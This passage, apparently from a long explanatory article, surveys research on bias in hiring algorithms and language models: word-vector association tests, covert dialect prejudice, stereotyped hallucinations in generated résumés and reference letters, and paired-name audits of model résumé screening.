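Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from nearly 40,000 later applicants. They updated the models after every 100 applicants. The table compares the results with the recruiters' choices.

| Who selects | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Interviewees the company would hire |
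|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model that repeats past success | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model that also explores | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The exploring model would have more than doubled both the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants and the share of interviews that led to a hire. Asian applicants' share of interviews would have fallen from 57 to 43 percent, accounting for most of the shift, while white applicants' share would hardly have changed. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

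These are estimates from old records, and neither model affected who got an interview. For applicants the company never interviewed, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar people it did interview. The models could learn only from applicants whom both they and the recruiters had selected, which slowed their learning. The company also decided whom to hire, so any bias among its interviewers would carry over into the "hired" label.

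Li and colleagues found no report of an employer using this kind of model. A simpler form of exploration is to let some applicants past the algorithm at random. Bana, who worked on a study of audited hiring algorithms, recommended this to employers in an interview with the trade publication HR Dive, so that they could see how well people the software would have rejected perform. This requires extra interviews, but it provides the outcome data that selective labels leave out.

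### Are algorithms fairer than recruiters?

Later field experiments have compared commercial tools with recruiters. In one set, Avery and co-authors found that women were more likely to complete a job application when they expected an AI tool to assess them instead of a person. Human evaluators rated women lower than men when they did not have the tool's scores, and showing evaluators the scores closed the gap.

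In a larger experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the tool's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of people from under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, was over 7 points higher.

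The researchers also followed the applicants' careers for a year, because a more diverse shortlist is not necessarily a fairer one. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a job and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored later answers. These results favour the tool, but career success is an imperfect label too, since other employers' prejudices affect who gets a job.

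The way a tool collects interviews can undo some of the benefit. In the experiment, about 85 percent of applicants continued when there was no interview, roughly 68 percent when there was a live online interview, and 40 percent when they had to record their answers alone. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer that adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring may therefore rate women more favourably but receive fewer interviews from them.

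## How do stereotypes get from the internet into a language model?

A language model can inherit bias from ordinary text, even without records of past decisions, because training turns patterns of word use into distances between words. Researchers first measured this in word vectors, a simpler technology that became popular after 2013.

### From neighbouring words to distances

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Word2vec, a widely used program, learns these lists by predicting which words occur near each other. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number in a word's vector by the matching number in a possible neighbour's vector and adds up the results. The larger this sum, called the dot product, the more probable the neighbour is.

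Suppose "she" or "he" occurs near "nurse" 100 times in some text, and 80 of those are "she". To match these counts, the program has to make "she" four times as probable as "he" near "nurse", so the dot product of "nurse" with "she" has to exceed its dot product with "he" by ln 4, or 1.39. If "engineer" has the opposite proportions, the difference is −1.39, and for a word that occurs equally often with both pronouns it is zero. The direction from "he" to "she" therefore gives every word a position on a scale, even though nobody gave the program any information about sex.

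Words that keep the same company also end up close together, even if they never share a sentence, because the program has to make similar predictions for them. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of the vector u. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, the cosine is 0.

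Counting word pairs would give a different result. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", since people tend not to state what everyone assumes. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", because it reflects all the words that occur around "nurse".

### The analogy test and its missing answers

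Differences between vectors carry meaning too. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to x" by arithmetic. Bolukbasi and colleagues, including Adam Kalai, who later became known for his work on hallucination, applied the same arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News. For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", the result was "homemaker".

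To look for such pairs systematically, they scored every pair of words x and y by

cos(she − he, x − y)

and counted only pairs no more than a distance of 1 apart, which keeps the two words related in meaning. Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least half of the ten called 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

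The objection to this test is that it rules out the unbiased answer. If x and y are the same word, x − y is zero and has no direction, so "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" can never appear in the list. Programs that solve the ordinary puzzle usually have a similar restriction, because they exclude the three words in the question as answers. For example, if "doctor" is at −0.1 on a gender scale, "nurse" is at 0.6, and the step from "man" to "woman" is 0.3, then the same step from "doctor" leads to 0.2, which is 0.3 away from "doctor" and 0.4 away from "nurse". "Doctor" is closer, but the program isn't allowed to choose it, so it answers "nurse".

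The objection weakens the famous analogies more than the general finding. Bolukbasi and colleagues also placed occupations directly on a scale from "he" to "she", a method that excludes no answer. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and at 0.81 with positions in a second set of vectors, trained on web pages by another method.

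The vectors also contain proxies for gender. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender direction from both "receptionist" and "softball" eliminates 67 percent of their similarity. A search engine that used such vectors to rank two otherwise identical web pages of computer science students could put John's above Mary's.

### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced analogies with the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares whole lists of words. The test is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. The Word Embedding Association Test uses cosines between word vectors in place of reaction times.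 *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, the association is

s(w) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B)

and the effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

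In an invented example, X consists of "engineer" and "scientist", Y consists of "nurse" and "librarian", A is a list of male words, and B is a list of female words.

| Word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| scientist | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| nurse | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| librarian | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

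The averages are 0.08 and −0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.086, so d is 0.16/0.086, or 1.86 out of a maximum of 2. If every association were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.86, so it measures how cleanly the lists separate and is a poor measure of how strong the associations are. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

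Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies so they could not pick convenient ones.

| Association in the vectors | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 |
| White American names with pleasant words, Black American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 |
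| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 1.81 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.24 |

They repeated the test with the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, apart from a few that were too rare, and the white names were again closer to pleasant words (effect size 1.50). A program could therefore learn to treat those names differently without seeing a hiring decision, though this doesn't explain why employers called fewer Black applicants.

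They then measured how strongly the vectors associated the names of 50 occupations with female words, and compared the results with official figures for the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the share of women accounts for about 81 percent of the variation in the associations. This shows that the vectors order and space the jobs much as the labour market does. It doesn't show that the gaps between jobs are the right size, because the correlation would be just as high if the vectors exaggerated every gap in the same proportion.

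### Accurate about a group, unfair to a person

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call any prior information a bias, and keep the word "prejudice" for biases that do harm. Their test uses the same calculation to detect a preference for flowers, the sex ratio of nurses and a dislike of Black names. Nothing in the geometry of the word vectors distinguishes harmless, accurate and prejudiced associations, so the researchers argue that people have to use their knowledge of society to tell them apart.

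Some unfair uses of an accurate statistic are bad reasoning. If 90 percent of nurses are women, a nurse you have never met is probably a woman. But the men who apply for a nursing post may be just as capable as the women. A program that marks them down because it associates "nurse" with "she" is treating a figure about who does the job as evidence of who does it well.

Statistics that do bear on ability are a harder case. Suppose 60 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another have a skill, and an employer gives everyone a test that 90 percent of skilled people and 10 percent of unskilled people pass. Among those who pass, 93 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second have the skill. An accurate model will rank an applicant from the first group above one from the second with the same result, because more of the other applicants in the first group have the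 skill.

Allowing this would help the employer make slightly fewer mistakes, but the second applicant has passed the same test and can do nothing about the other people in the group. The gain in accuracy also shrinks as the employer finds out more about the individual. With a test that 99 percent of skilled and 1 percent of unskilled people pass, the gap falls from three percentage points to about a third of a point. If the groups differ because of past exclusion, decisions based on the difference help preserve it. Narayanan made this point when the *Science* paper came out, telling the University of Bath (2017) that AI systems "may be perpetuating historical patterns of bias" that society wants to leave behind.

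### Direct questions and indirect tests

A modern language model also starts with a vector for each token, but it recalculates the vectors at every layer based on the surrounding text, so "nurse" no longer has a fixed position. The companies that own the leading models often keep these vectors private. Post-training also makes stereotypes harder to detect, because it teaches models to avoid them when a question raises them openly.

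In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on a standard test. When the questions gave too little information to say which of two people fitted a stereotype, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each. To measure bias, they added the share of one label's words that fit the stereotype to the same share for the other label, and subtracted 1. The score runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no bias.

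In one typical reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", it gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", which scores 1.

Researchers tested eight models for 21 stereotypes and found a bias on 19. The bias on sexual orientation was positive. When the researchers averaged the results by category, the scores from the prompts correlated at 0.72 with associations in a set of OpenAI text vectors, which suggests that the two methods measure much the same thing.

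One obvious weakness of the test is that it gives the model no way to decline. If a model always writes the more probable label, a preference of 51 to 49 scores the same as one of 99 to 1. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to race. Bai and colleagues do not think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model that has not learned stereotypes cannot recognise them.

They therefore tested decisions too. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the white candidate for the executive post more often. When the word test and a decision were in the same prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. However, the model had already seen the word list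 when it decided, and the list may have influenced its choice. The bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It said yes to women studying science in 91 percent of cases and to women studying humanities in all cases.

### Dialect prejudice

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests language models without names or labels that show a question concerns race or sex. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy". They then divided each word's probability after the original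 by its probability after the translation and took the natural logarithm. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the original and 0.001 after the translation, the result is ln 2, or 0.69. Comparing unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives they linked with the dialect most resembled those that American students chose for Black people in a 1933 survey, including "ignorant" and "lazy". When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant".

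Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match speakers with occupations. The jobs least associated with African American English included professor, psychologist and economist, and those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. The association accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in the jobs' prestige. In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. Tweets in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results.

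They argue that the two kinds of answer differ because developers know about open racism and train against it, whereas the usual training examples never teach a model to treat two dialects alike. GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback, unlike GPT-3. Its adjectives for African Americans scored 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, up from 0.22 for GPT-3. Its adjectives for speakers of the dialect scored −1.03, compared with −1.15 for GPT-3, a difference that could be due to chance.

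### What newer models do

All those models are now outdated. Researchers have since repeated both kinds of test on models from 2025 and early 2026, though apparently not yet on GPT-6 or Claude Fable. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test 50 times on each of 15 stereotypes, with and without letting the models reason before answering.

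| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations had survived in all four families. Reasoning cut Claude's score by about 70 percent. OpenAI's score also fell, but that result is less informative because the comparison is between two different models. Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near mentions of bad things. Reasoning did not weaken those associations, so it probably gives a model the chance to recognise a sensitive topic and apply its post-training, without changing the underlying associations.

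*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with questions whose right answer was "unknown", and hinted at people's identity through habits or appearance. Llama 3.1 declined to answer when the text called someone a Muslim, but gave a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". In open-weight models, bias was more than six times as high with hints as with explicit labels, and it was worst for caste. In three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, bias was nearly the same with hints as with labels. This is the best evidence so far that developers can close the gap, but it does not cover race, because people did not agree closely enough on what any of the racial hints meant.

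*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) applied the word test to a Dutch street dialect that grew up among young people in cities with many migrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for linking the dialect's words with migrants, and larger and newer models generally scored higher. Dutch people made the same link. The association is largely accurate as a statement about where the dialect comes from, so a better model should be expected to learn it. It becomes a prejudice if the model also rates the speaker lower.

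Language models still reproduce stereotypes about people who write in African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports tests of 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated writers of the dialect as less hireable, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, 11 of them by a statistically significant margin. The gaps were larger for "professional tone", but that is partly a judgement of the text, while the other two ratings are judgements of the writer.

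Asking a model to compare texts side by side can increase its bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits, first one at a time and then together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was 52 percent larger when the model saw both versions at once. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompts increased the bias further in two of the three models, although naming a race had made the models in Hofmann's study more favourable. Post-training may have taught models to be careful when a prompt names a race but not when it names a dialect. Employers also ask for a side-by-side comparison when they have a model rank job applications.

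## What does a model invent about people it knows little about?

When a prompt leaves out a detail about a person, a model that doesn't abstain supplies one that is probable given the rest of the prompt. A name or pronoun changes what is probable. Suppose 55 percent of the male engineers in the training text lead a team, compared with 45 percent of the female engineers. A model asked for a short biography of an engineer called Greg will write that he leads a team more often than it would for Emily, though it has no information about whether either of them does. The claim about leading a team is a hallucination, and the difference in how often it appears for the two names is inherited bias.

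### How choosing the likeliest word exaggerates a pattern

The size of that difference depends on how the program picks words. Suppose 70 percent of the nurses in the training text are women, and a well-calibrated model has to choose between "she" and "he" for a nurse whose sex the prompt does not give. If it draws a word at random according to its probabilities, it writes "she" 70 percent of the time, which matches the text. If it always takes the most likely word, it writes "she" every time, even though its probabilities are the same.

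Developers can set anything in between with the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the share for "she" becomes 0.49/0.58, or 84 percent.

| Temperature | Nurses the model calls "she" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
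| Close to 0 | 100% |

A model that always chose the likelier option would give a team to every engineer named Greg and to none named Emily, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

This exaggeration also makes the model more accurate. If 70 of 100 real nurses are women, a model that always writes "she" is right 70 times. A model that randomly writes "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time is right 58 times on average (for 49 women and 9 men). A test that counts only right answers therefore gives a higher score to the model that always writes "she".

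Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification of this kind in programs that label pictures. In one collection, women made up 67 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures, but 84 percent of the people cooking in the program's labels for new pictures. The program predicted the activity and the person's sex together, so it could use the cooking to guess the sex when the picture was unclear. A program that recognised the cook's sex in half the pictures and guessed "woman" in the other half would label almost exactly 84 percent of the cooks as women.

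Cooking was an extreme case. On average, the program exaggerated the imbalance by 5.0 percentage points for activities, and a similar program exaggerated it by 3.6 points for objects in a second collection. Fewer than half of the activities showed any exaggeration. The average rose to 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70 percent of the people in the training pictures. Most pictures presumably show the person clearly enough that the program doesn't have to guess.

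### Reference letters from the same biography

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested what models add when the prompt already describes a person's career. They changed the names and pronouns in Wikipedia biographies so that the same career was a man's in one version and a woman's in another. They then had two early chatbots write reference letters from these biographies, and collected 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca.

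In both models, letters for men contained a larger share of "agentic" sentences, which present a person as leading or taking the initiative. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. Given the same biography with only the name and pronouns changed, ChatGPT described the woman as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry".

The researchers also tested whether the hallucinated sentences in the letters were more biased. They used a separate program to check whether the biography implied each sentence, and counted a sentence as hallucinated if it didn't. They compared these sentences with the full letters, not with the biographies. In ChatGPT's letters, the hallucinated sentences about men were more formal and more positive than the letters as a whole, and those about women were less agentic. In Alpaca's, they were more positive for men, and less formal and less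 agentic for women. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models amplify gender bias when they hallucinate.

The study is good evidence that a name changes the tone of a letter, but its tests do not show that the gap between men and women is wider in the invented parts. The tests looked only for an increase on each measure for men and only for a decrease for women. Six of the 12 tests found the expected change. The other six have p-values of 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the result moved clearly in the other direction. On every measure, both sexes moved the same way. Unsupported sentences were less agentic for men as well as women, and more positive for women as well as men. That would happen if these sentences were mostly general praise, such as calling someone "a joy to work with".

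### Résumés written from a name

A model must invent much more when it receives only a name. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 32 names to GPT-3.5, told it each person was applying for a position in the United States, and had it write ten résumés per name. They chose names unlikely to suggest an immigrant.

The women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than the men's, except for women with Asian names. The women's jobs also looked more junior, but that difference could be due to chance. The model gave most of the engineering and computing jobs to men, and it gave no engineering jobs to people with Black-sounding names. It listed Spanish on 65 percent of the résumés with Hispanic names. Of the 80 résumés with Asian names, 15 included work and education in Asia, whereas no résumé with a white or Black name included work or education abroad. One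 Hispanic woman's résumé listed a green card.

Other invented details were the same for all or most of the 320 people. Everyone had a bachelor's degree as their highest degree, and 72 percent had graduated between 2018 and 2022. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that many sample résumés on the web are for young people looking for their first job. If so, the most common kind of résumé crowded out the others, much as in the nurse example.

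Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied the stereotype that women are younger than men. The American census shows no systematic age difference between working women and working men, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were younger. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger on average than male ones. The pattern also appeared in text. Across 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", the more strongly GPT-2 associated a category with men, the more it associated that category with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

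GPT-4o mini then wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names. On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. Armstrong's gap could partly reflect the different jobs GPT-3.5 gave women, but these résumés covered the same occupations for both sexes.

The nurse example starts from an accurate statistic, but in this case the training text misrepresents the ages of working women, so a model could match the text perfectly and still be wrong. The comparison with the census is fairly coarse because the researchers had official figures broken down by both age and sex only for whole industries, not for single occupations.

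GPT-4o mini also scored the finished résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. These effects are small, but they illustrate how a screener will treat invented dates in a chatbot-drafted résumé as facts if the applicant doesn't correct them.

A model can also reveal a person's sex without inventing anything unflattering. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) added German and Turkish names to 30 nameless profiles of real job-seekers and had models write résumés from them, with instructions to make realistic assumptions about anything missing. They then deleted the names from the résumés, made the German job titles gender-neutral, and trained a logistic regression to predict the sex each name had signalled.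 It was right 83 percent of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 88 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The main clue to gender was the neutral word *Fachkraft*, meaning "specialist", which the models used more often for women. They more often called men *Fachmann*, which the clean-up merged with its feminine form while leaving *Fachkraft* unchanged. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent tendency to describe men as leaders and women as warm, and the classifier could barely tell Turkish names from German ones. The word choice looks more like a habit of German usage than a judgement about women, but a later screening program could still learn to penalise it as a proxy for gender. The researchers did not test whether any program does.

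### Summaries of a complete résumé

A full résumé leaves a model less to make up, and names then seem to have less effect. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise résumés under different names, sometimes with matching clubs and awards added. They compared the summaries on five measures, including reading ease, reading time and how positive the wording was. Changing the race a name suggested made a statistically significant difference in up to 20 percent of tests, while changing the sex did so in at most 3 percent. These percentages show how often differences appeared but not how large they were.

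In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separated facts from opinions. Four models wrote nearly a million résumé summaries, each with three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups. The factual sentences stayed largely the same across names, and the average tone hardly changed, but the fourth sentence occasionally changed a lot. For one candidate for chief executive, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but under a Black man's name it listed staff management as part of the candidate's experience.

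To test whether this affected ratings, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score the candidates out of ten from their résumés, from Gemma's summaries, or from only the fourth sentence of each summary. The scores under the eight names differed by two points or more in 5.4 percent of cases with the résumés, 5.9 percent with the whole summaries, and 14.0 percent with the fourth sentence alone.

No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence, so an audit that compared only group averages would have missed the problem. Much of the problem was unrelated to identity. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name also did. Names still had some effect, since swapping names between racial groups usually caused more large changes than swapping them within a group.

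Keita and colleagues also found that the wording of a résumé affects how models describe a candidate more than the name does. Five models wrote short hiring recommendations for men and women with the same work history, but the researchers had put warmer words into the women's résumés. The models used warmer adjectives for the women, largely following the wording of the résumés. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely made a detectable difference to the adjectives.

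### Are models wrong about some groups more often?

The singleton bound suggests that a model will make more errors about real people whose details rarely appear in its training text. This can produce a gap in error rates between groups even if the model treats them alike. Suppose it is wrong on 10 percent of questions about famous people and 60 percent of questions about obscure people, whatever their sex. If half the men on a list but only a fifth of the women are famous, the error rate is 35 percent for the men and 50 percent for the women.

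*Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (2024) supports this explanation. GPT models recalled actors more often than actresses, but recalled female Nobel Prize winners more often than male ones. In both cases the models did better on the sex with more written about it. The female Nobel winners had on average 3.6 times as many search results as the men, while female Oscar winners had 17 percent fewer than male ones. Only 5 percent of the Nobel winners were women, though, so the Nobel comparison rests on few people.

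Models' accuracy also varies by country. *Place Matters* (2025) describes a study in which Moayeri and colleagues asked models the same questions, such as how large the population is, about many countries. The models were consistently less accurate about Sub-Saharan Africa than about North America, though the questions covered facts about countries rather than about the people who live there.

Two studies looked at the names that models give when they are wrong. *NameBERT* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. The model answered 33.6 percent correctly, and its accuracy varied with the ethnic origin that the name suggested, though English names did not do best. Its wrong answers had much the same mix of origins as the right ones, so it was not simply replacing unfamiliar names with English ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined authors that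 models had invented for academic papers. Chinese names made up 17.3 percent of these, compared with 16.2 percent of the names in a collection of 1.9 million real papers. Both studies used software to infer ethnicity from names. Similar overall proportions can also hide individual substitutions that cancel out.

This evidence is thin. None of these studies separates the effect of fame from that of identity, which would require comparing errors in biographies of people who differ in sex or country but have the same amount written about them. None tests the leading models of late 2026 either.

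### Why one repair may not fix both failures

Stereotyped inventions and ordinary hallucinations have a common statistical cause, but fixing one may not fix the other. If a developer makes a model give Emily and Greg six years of experience each, the bias is gone, but the model has still invented both figures.

Supplying the facts may not remove bias either. ChatGPT had details of each person's career when it wrote Wan's reference letters, and it still praised men and women differently. A fact-checker could not have refuted that praise. A letter can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, if it mentions a man's promotions and a woman's helpfulness when both people were promoted and helpful.

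Replacing wrong answers with "I don't know" removes false statements, but the model can still answer fewer questions about one group than another. If the model in the example about famous people did this for every wrong answer, it would answer 65 percent of the questions about men and 50 percent of those about women, so it would be less useful to someone asking about women.

Some fixes for one problem worsen another. Raising the temperature makes a model generate male nurses again, but it also makes the model more likely to give an improbable wrong date for someone whose birthday it has learned. More training text could supply birthdays that the model lacks, but if that text came from the same media, it would also strengthen the association between women and youth.

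## Do current language models discriminate between job applicants?

Researchers find little or no consistent preference for one race or sex when the newest language models screen identical résumés under different names. Many models from 2024 and 2025 slightly favoured women and Black applicants in such tests. The evidence on pay, age and disability is less reassuring, and the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

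### The same résumé under two names

Gao and colleagues adapted Kline and colleagues' audit of employers. They invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. Fourteen models, each playing a hiring manager, read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave its most likely answer, and switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models.

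Only discordant pairs, in which the two applicants get different answers, contribute to the callback gap. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of them out of 24,024 pairs. Only the applicant with the white name got a yes in 953, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the total number of pairs, which is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If the race a name suggests made no difference, a discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

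χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo the value is 509²/1,396, or 186, which rules out chance for practical purposes. Claude 3 Haiku split 1,099 to 1,183 in favour of Black names. Its value is 83²/2,282, or 3.0, so that gap may be due to chance. The four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, but the conclusions held when the researchers allowed for this.

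They also tested 13 of the models for sex discrimination, with 48,048 pairs each. The table shows seven models. A positive gap means the model favoured white names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
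| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine still favoured Black names under a stricter standard that accounts for the number of models tested. Of the 12 later models tested for sex bias, ten favoured women, and none favoured men by more than chance would explain.

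A model can show almost no average gap between Black and white names and still change many individual decisions when the name changes. GPT-oss-120b advanced only 13 percent of applicants and gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, split almost evenly between those favoring the white name and those favoring the Black name (1,382 and 1,421, in one order or the other). Of the applicants it advanced under a white name, it rejected more than two-fifths when the same profile had a Black name, and the share was similar in reverse. Race made no measurable difference on average, but an individual's result could depend on the particular name or on random variation between runs. At the other extreme, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of applicants, so its gap means it rejected about 10 percent of those with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names.

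### Is the model's age the explanation?

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the panel from before 2024, so the evidence for a reversal depends on its result. Its gap is close to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among employers, but other researchers have not consistently found a gap. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier audits of the same version of ChatGPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening and one that found neither.

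Experiments on sex bias provide direct evidence against a turning point in 2024. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation. Across all the models, a woman was about 14 percent more likely to be hired than a man with the same résumé.

Some later results are also exceptions to the reversal. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers had the models score about 361,000 generated résumés. They randomised qualifications and identities, rather than matching applicants in pairs, so that the groups would be equally strong on average. The models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, according to the researchers' summary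 in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for both sexes combined, which would hide a penalty for Black men if the same model favoured Black women.

The most widely quoted older result comes from a different kind of system, embedding models, which turn texts into vectors and rank résumés by how close they are to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan, at the University of Washington, found in 2024 that three such models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent of the time, and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's. Embedding models don't produce written answers, so the kind of training that teaches chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers would not necessarily change these rankings.

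### Did post-training cause the reversal?

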